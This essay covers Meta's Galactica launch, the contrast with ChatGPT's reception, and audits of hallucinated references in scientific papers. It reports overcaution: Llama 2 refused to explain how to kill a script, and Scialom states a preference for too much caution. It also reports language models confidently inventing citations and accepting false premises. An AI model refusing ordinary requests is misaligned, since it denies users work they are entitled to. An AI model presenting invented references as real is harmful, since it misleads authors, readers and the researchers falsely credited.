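The team later built the kind of model they regretted not having. Scialom told Latent Space that this version, Galactica Instruct, followed instructions and worked inside Overleaf. An author could ask it to swap two columns in a table, a tedious job in LaTeX, or to find a citation about bias in language models and add it to the bibliography. It was Meta's first project to collect human judgements for RLHF. Scialom said it worked very well when he tested it in Overleaf, but because of the backlash Meta never opened it to the public.

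If the tool was as good as Scialom remembers, the backlash deprived scientists of something useful, but no outsider has been able to check. The backlash may not have been the only reason they didn't get it. Scialom says ChatGPT's arrival led Meta's leadership to prioritize a general chat model, and he moved on to Llama 2.

Meta also changed how it released models. Pineau said that Galactica had come without a responsible use guide, "which we've learned to do", and that today she would "just manage the release". For Llama 2, in July 2023, Scialom's team had specialists try to provoke harmful answers before the launch. The team held back one of the model's four sizes, mainly because it did worse on a safety measure and they had no time to find out why. Some users then complained that Llama 2 was too cautious. In Scialom's example, a user asks how to kill a script, meaning to stop a program,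 and is told that killing is wrong. For an open model, he preferred too much caution to too little.

For the first Llama, in February 2023, Meta took a simpler precaution and required researchers to fill out a form to get it. When someone asked why, LeCun said that after Galactica, which had been open to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face" and said the model would destroy the fabric of society.

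The form is an understandable response to hostility, but it restricted access to Llama's weights, which didn't address most of what Galactica's critics had objected to. They had complained mainly about a public web page and the claims Meta made for it, and Galactica's weights had stayed available throughout. A week after Llama's release, someone posted a download link for its weights on the message board 4chan, so people could get the model without Meta's approval. This time, though, Meta had not put up a page where they could type a title and receive a scientific article.

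## Why ChatGPT was received differently

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Users soon found that it too could make false statements fluently and confidently, yet VentureBeat reported that it had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Galactica's makers and defenders have given several explanations for ChatGPT's different reception, which only partly agree.

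### The two announcements

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a model that "interacts in a conversational way". The company said this format let ChatGPT answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge false premises and turn down inappropriate requests. It called the release a research preview and said it wanted to learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. It did not promise that ChatGPT would write scientific papers, literature reviews or encyclopedia articles.

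| | Galactica demo | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Meta | OpenAI |
| Advertised use | Scientific questions, summaries, wiki articles, code | Conversation |
| Result | An article or other document | A reply the user can answer |
| Training | Continuing text, with some task examples mixed in | Continuing text, then example conversations and RLHF |
| Warning | The model may hallucinate | Answers may sound plausible and be wrong |

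OpenAI and Meta gave similar warnings. OpenAI listed plausible but incorrect answers as ChatGPT's first limitation. Meta's warning was harder to miss because it appeared with every result, but it conflicted with the site's invitation to generate wiki articles, while little else in OpenAI's post contradicted its warning.

OpenAI also asked users to report bad outputs through the interface, which was close to what Omar Sanseviero had suggested for Galactica. Users could also enter a feedback contest to win up to $500 in credits. OpenAI was particularly interested in harm that could occur without anyone trying to provoke it. LeCun had also said that the Galactica demo was meant to get feedback, but he then complained about much of what people sent.

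AI specialists criticised ChatGPT too. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, describes a flood of tweets about its outputs, some great and some troubling. Scialom told Latent Space that Galactica had admirers as well. The two models were received differently partly because their audiences differed. Galactica's reputation comes from two days of reactions, mostly from scientists and AI researchers, while ChatGPT's comes from millions of people over months, so nobody knows what the wider public would have thought of Galactica.

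### "Nothing revolutionary"

LeCun thinks the public misjudged ChatGPT. In January 2023 he told reporters and executives that it was "nothing revolutionary", though "well put together" (Carpenter, 2023, *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative’*). He also said that OpenAI was not particularly advanced compared with other labs (quoted in NYU Tandon, *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*). When this sounded resentful, he explained that he was criticising only the perception that ChatGPT was a unique breakthrough, not OpenAI's work or its claims.

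In December 2023, LeCun said that ChatGPT's impact had surprised everyone, including OpenAI (Nolan, *ChatGPT was treated like the 'second coming of the messiah'*). According to a secondhand account, he said in 2025 that Meta had concluded from Galactica that the world was not ready for such a tool, and had then been baffled by the enthusiasm for ChatGPT.

LeCun was largely right about the technology. OpenAI wrote that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data, and that the underlying model had finished training in early 2022. But people don't choose a tool for its novelty, and LeCun's remark that ChatGPT was "well put together" partly explains why they liked it.

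It seems more likely that Meta mistook scientists' anger over one launch for public opinion than that the public became ready for such a tool in 13 days.

### Meta's name and the chat window

Taylor told Lambert that the language-model revolution was never going to start at a big technology company. People still associated Meta with the 2016 American election, he said, so the breakthrough had to come from a company with less "reputational baggage". Fast Company Middle East reports that LeCun had often seen Meta hold back technology for fear of legal risk and public backlash. Carpenter notes that LeCun was among those who thought Google was moving more slowly than OpenAI because it had more to lose.

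Meta's reputation probably made the criticism harsher, but it did not cause Galactica's errors. Black would have found the same invented references if a start-up had made the model. Researchers also welcomed Meta's Llama three months later, so Meta's name alone was not enough to make them reject a language model.

Taylor also credits much of ChatGPT's success to the chat interface, which he calls the "winning UX" (user experience). Galactica's demo returned something that looked like a finished document. ChatGPT users who disliked an answer could object, ask for a shorter version or try another question, so a mistake was less likely to make them give up. A chat reply also looks less like a published source.

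InstructGPT offers some support for this view. It was trained similarly but had no chat window, and it caused no comparable sensation. But OpenAI had offered it mainly to developers, while ChatGPT was free and open to anyone, so easy access may have mattered as much as the chat format.

A chat interface evidently wasn't enough without a model that people wanted to talk to. Meta released its own chatbot, BlenderBot 3, in the summer of 2022 and, as Carpenter recalls, got a barrage of bad press because it was sometimes incoherent, offensive or prone to conspiracy theories. When Scialom told Krohn that the chat interface was the magic behind ChatGPT, he included the model's ability to follow instructions, such as a request to turn an answer into bullet points, but that ability comes from training.

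### Would more training have saved Galactica?

Scialom and Taylor disagree most clearly about training. Scialom told Krohn that Galactica would have "worked so well" after instruction tuning. Taylor doubts that a better model would have helped. He is less doubtful about RLHF, but isn't sure it would have made a difference for a project from Meta.

Scialom and Taylor are partly answering different questions, Scialom about how well the tool would have worked and Taylor about how people would have received it. A better Galactica could still have met a hostile audience. But Taylor's "at all" seems too strong, because some of the hostility was a response to particular outputs that training can prevent.

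In VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, the reporter, who is Jewish, recalls her disappointment at Galactica's antisemitic output. She asked ChatGPT whether it knew any antisemitic jokes and was happy to find that it had safeguards. This is only one person's reaction, but she judged both systems on the same fault and preferred ChatGPT, which had more training.

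OpenAI tuned ChatGPT on conversations in which people had written both the user's and the assistant's parts. For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it used people's rankings of several replies to train a reward model, which then scored ChatGPT's answers.

Such training doesn't automatically teach a model to question a false premise. In an example from OpenAI, a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then played along by imagining the visit. InstructGPT, which was also trained with RLHF, replied that Columbus had come in 2015 and was very excited to be there. Galactica might therefore still have written the article about bears in space even with InstructGPT's training.

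OpenAI also gave three reasons why false answers were hard to fix:

1. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth. The model learns to produce answers that people prefer, and people may prefer a convincing false one.
2. Training the model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it could have answered correctly.
3. The best answer depends on what the model knows, but a human trainer writes what the human knows. If a trainer correctly answers an obscure question, a model that lacks the fact may learn to answer such questions confidently anyway.

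The third problem is especially relevant to references. Krohn remarked that ChatGPT became famous for plausible citations to works that don't exist, and that lawyers had presented invented cases to a judge. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which language models hallucinated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they generated, depending on the model and the date. More training would probably have spared Meta some of the worst screenshots, but Black could still have found fake papers.

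### What people expected

Taylor also thought Galactica's reception depended on what people compared it with. He told Lambert that a new technology is never better than the old one in every way, and that the natural comparison for a language model is a search engine. The model gives up some factual accuracy but can combine ideas and write something new. That tradeoff benefits someone who wants a poem, but may make the model useless to someone who wants a reference.

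The difference in expectations fits the criticism of Galactica well, since scientists were judging a tool for science by whether its science was right. They had reason to do so, because the Galactica team had presented the model as an improvement on search engines and Meta had advertised it for finding out about the literature. OpenAI described ChatGPT more broadly and vaguely, which left users free to discover what it was good at. Many of them also asked it factual questions, so lower expectations alone can't explain its popularity.

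These explanations can all be true, and Taylor said that ChatGPT's success was "not monocausal". They also depend on one another. Chat works much better with a model trained for it, and a company that makes a modest promise gives its critics less to test. Separating the causes would require launches that differed in only one respect, such as ChatGPT under Meta's name or Galactica with the same page but more training. Galactica and ChatGPT differed in at least five respects, so almost any of the explanations fits. Comparisons with InstructGPT, BlenderBot 3 and Llama help a little, but each of those releases also differed in several ways.

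Of the explanations for why scientists attacked Galactica, its promised use has the best evidence, because Davis and Black cited Meta's promises when they explained their objections. The chat format and the training seem more important in explaining why the public liked ChatGPT. Meta's reputation may have made the attack on Galactica worse, but it explains little about why so many people kept using ChatGPT.

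### Black's forecast and LeCun's reply

The two sides also disagreed about how language models would affect science. Black warned in 2022 that Galactica was potentially "distorting and dangerous for science" and could begin an era of deep scientific fakes. In the August 2024 exchange over who had killed the demo, LeCun replied that language models had not hurt scientific publishing, let alone destroyed it. "If anything, it was actually helpful," he wrote, as quoted by Naik.

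Researchers can now check part of this by looking up whether cited papers exist. Zhao and colleagues looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers and in PubMed Central, an archive of mostly biomedical journal articles. Some real references never match a database, for instance because of bad formatting, so the team counted as hallucinated only the share of unmatched references above the pre-ChatGPT level.

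By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly serves the social sciences and law. If the trend continued through December, the four collections would have gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, around the time LeCun said publishing had not been harmed.

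The details resemble what Black had feared. Most of the affected papers contained a few invented references among many real ones, which looks more like authors trusting a tool too much than fraud by a small group. The team estimated that 78.8% of non-existent references got past arXiv's moderators, and found that 85.3% of those in bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal versions. When the names on an invented paper matched real researchers, those researchers tended to have published a lot already.

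Black also expected other authors to copy the fake references. The audit can't measure this well, because the team accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so it would have counted a fake reference as real if enough papers had copied it.

A second audit gives much lower numbers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. At least one fabricated reference appeared in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* adds that 91% of the references flagged by the automated system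 were fabricated.

The gap between the audits is large. Zhao's papers from PubMed Central had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% comes to roughly one hallucinated reference for every seven papers. Topaz's figures for 2025 come to about one for every 320 papers. The samples and dates differ somewhat, but the methods probably explain more of the gap. Topaz's team counted references it could identify as fabricated, and may have missed many. Zhao's team counted a statistical excess, which could include other changes in how people cite. The true rate is uncertain, but both teams found a steep rise.

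Even experts on language models have let hallucinated references through. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found them in nearly 300 papers from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. The numbers are smaller in computing education, where *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 17 hallucinated references in the 2026 proceedings of the SIGCSE conference. That is up from 3 the year before, but the paper still calls them relatively rare.

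### More papers, and new rules

Publishing is under strain from the number of new papers as well as from invented references. The Galactica team had set out to help scientists cope with an average of 516 new papers a day on arXiv. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, or about 1,345 a day, according to Avasthi (2026). arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, attributes the surge mainly to the output of AI tools, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), which cited Nature. Gault (2026) writes that moderators were struggling to keep up.

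arXiv has responded with three sets of restrictions. In autumn 2025 it stopped accepting computer science review papers that had not passed peer review, citing the amount of machine-written text in them. Literature reviews were one of the things Galactica was supposed to write. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, confirmed that machine-written text was more common in reviews, but estimated that there were almost six times as many machine-written papers of other kinds, which the rule didn't touch.

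In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as hallucinated references. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote that every author is responsible for the whole paper, however the text was produced, according to Research Information. This is close to LeCun's comparison with driving, in which the driver has to watch the road. The audits suggest that many authors don't check what the AI produces. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

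Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two papers a month, and rejected papers count towards the limit. Avasthi objects that the number of volunteer moderators now determines how much science gets published. She argues that people who work with AI can go from a question to a result in days, and that the results are still human science.

She has a point about the gain in speed. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that language models raise scientists' output, especially for less experienced researchers, who may have fewer resources. But more papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge. In Zhao and colleagues' data, authors who cited non-existent work had increased their output faster than comparable colleagues, by a factor of 1.33 to 3.13 depending on the collection.

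Black was right that false references would slip into real papers and credit real people with work they hadn't done. LeCun was right that publishing would survive, and the rise in output gives some support to his claim that language models help scientists. But fake references are multiplying and the largest preprint server limits submissions, so "not hurt" is no longer a fair description of publishing. It is harder to say whether the benefits outweigh the damage, because there are audits of bad references but no comparable count of good ideas.

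Neither man's forecasting record shows whether Meta handled Galactica well. The fake references of 2025 came almost entirely from other models, and they don't show that keeping one demo online would have made a noticeable difference. Even if publishing had not been harmed, Meta would still have advertised relevant references that its demo could not reliably supply.
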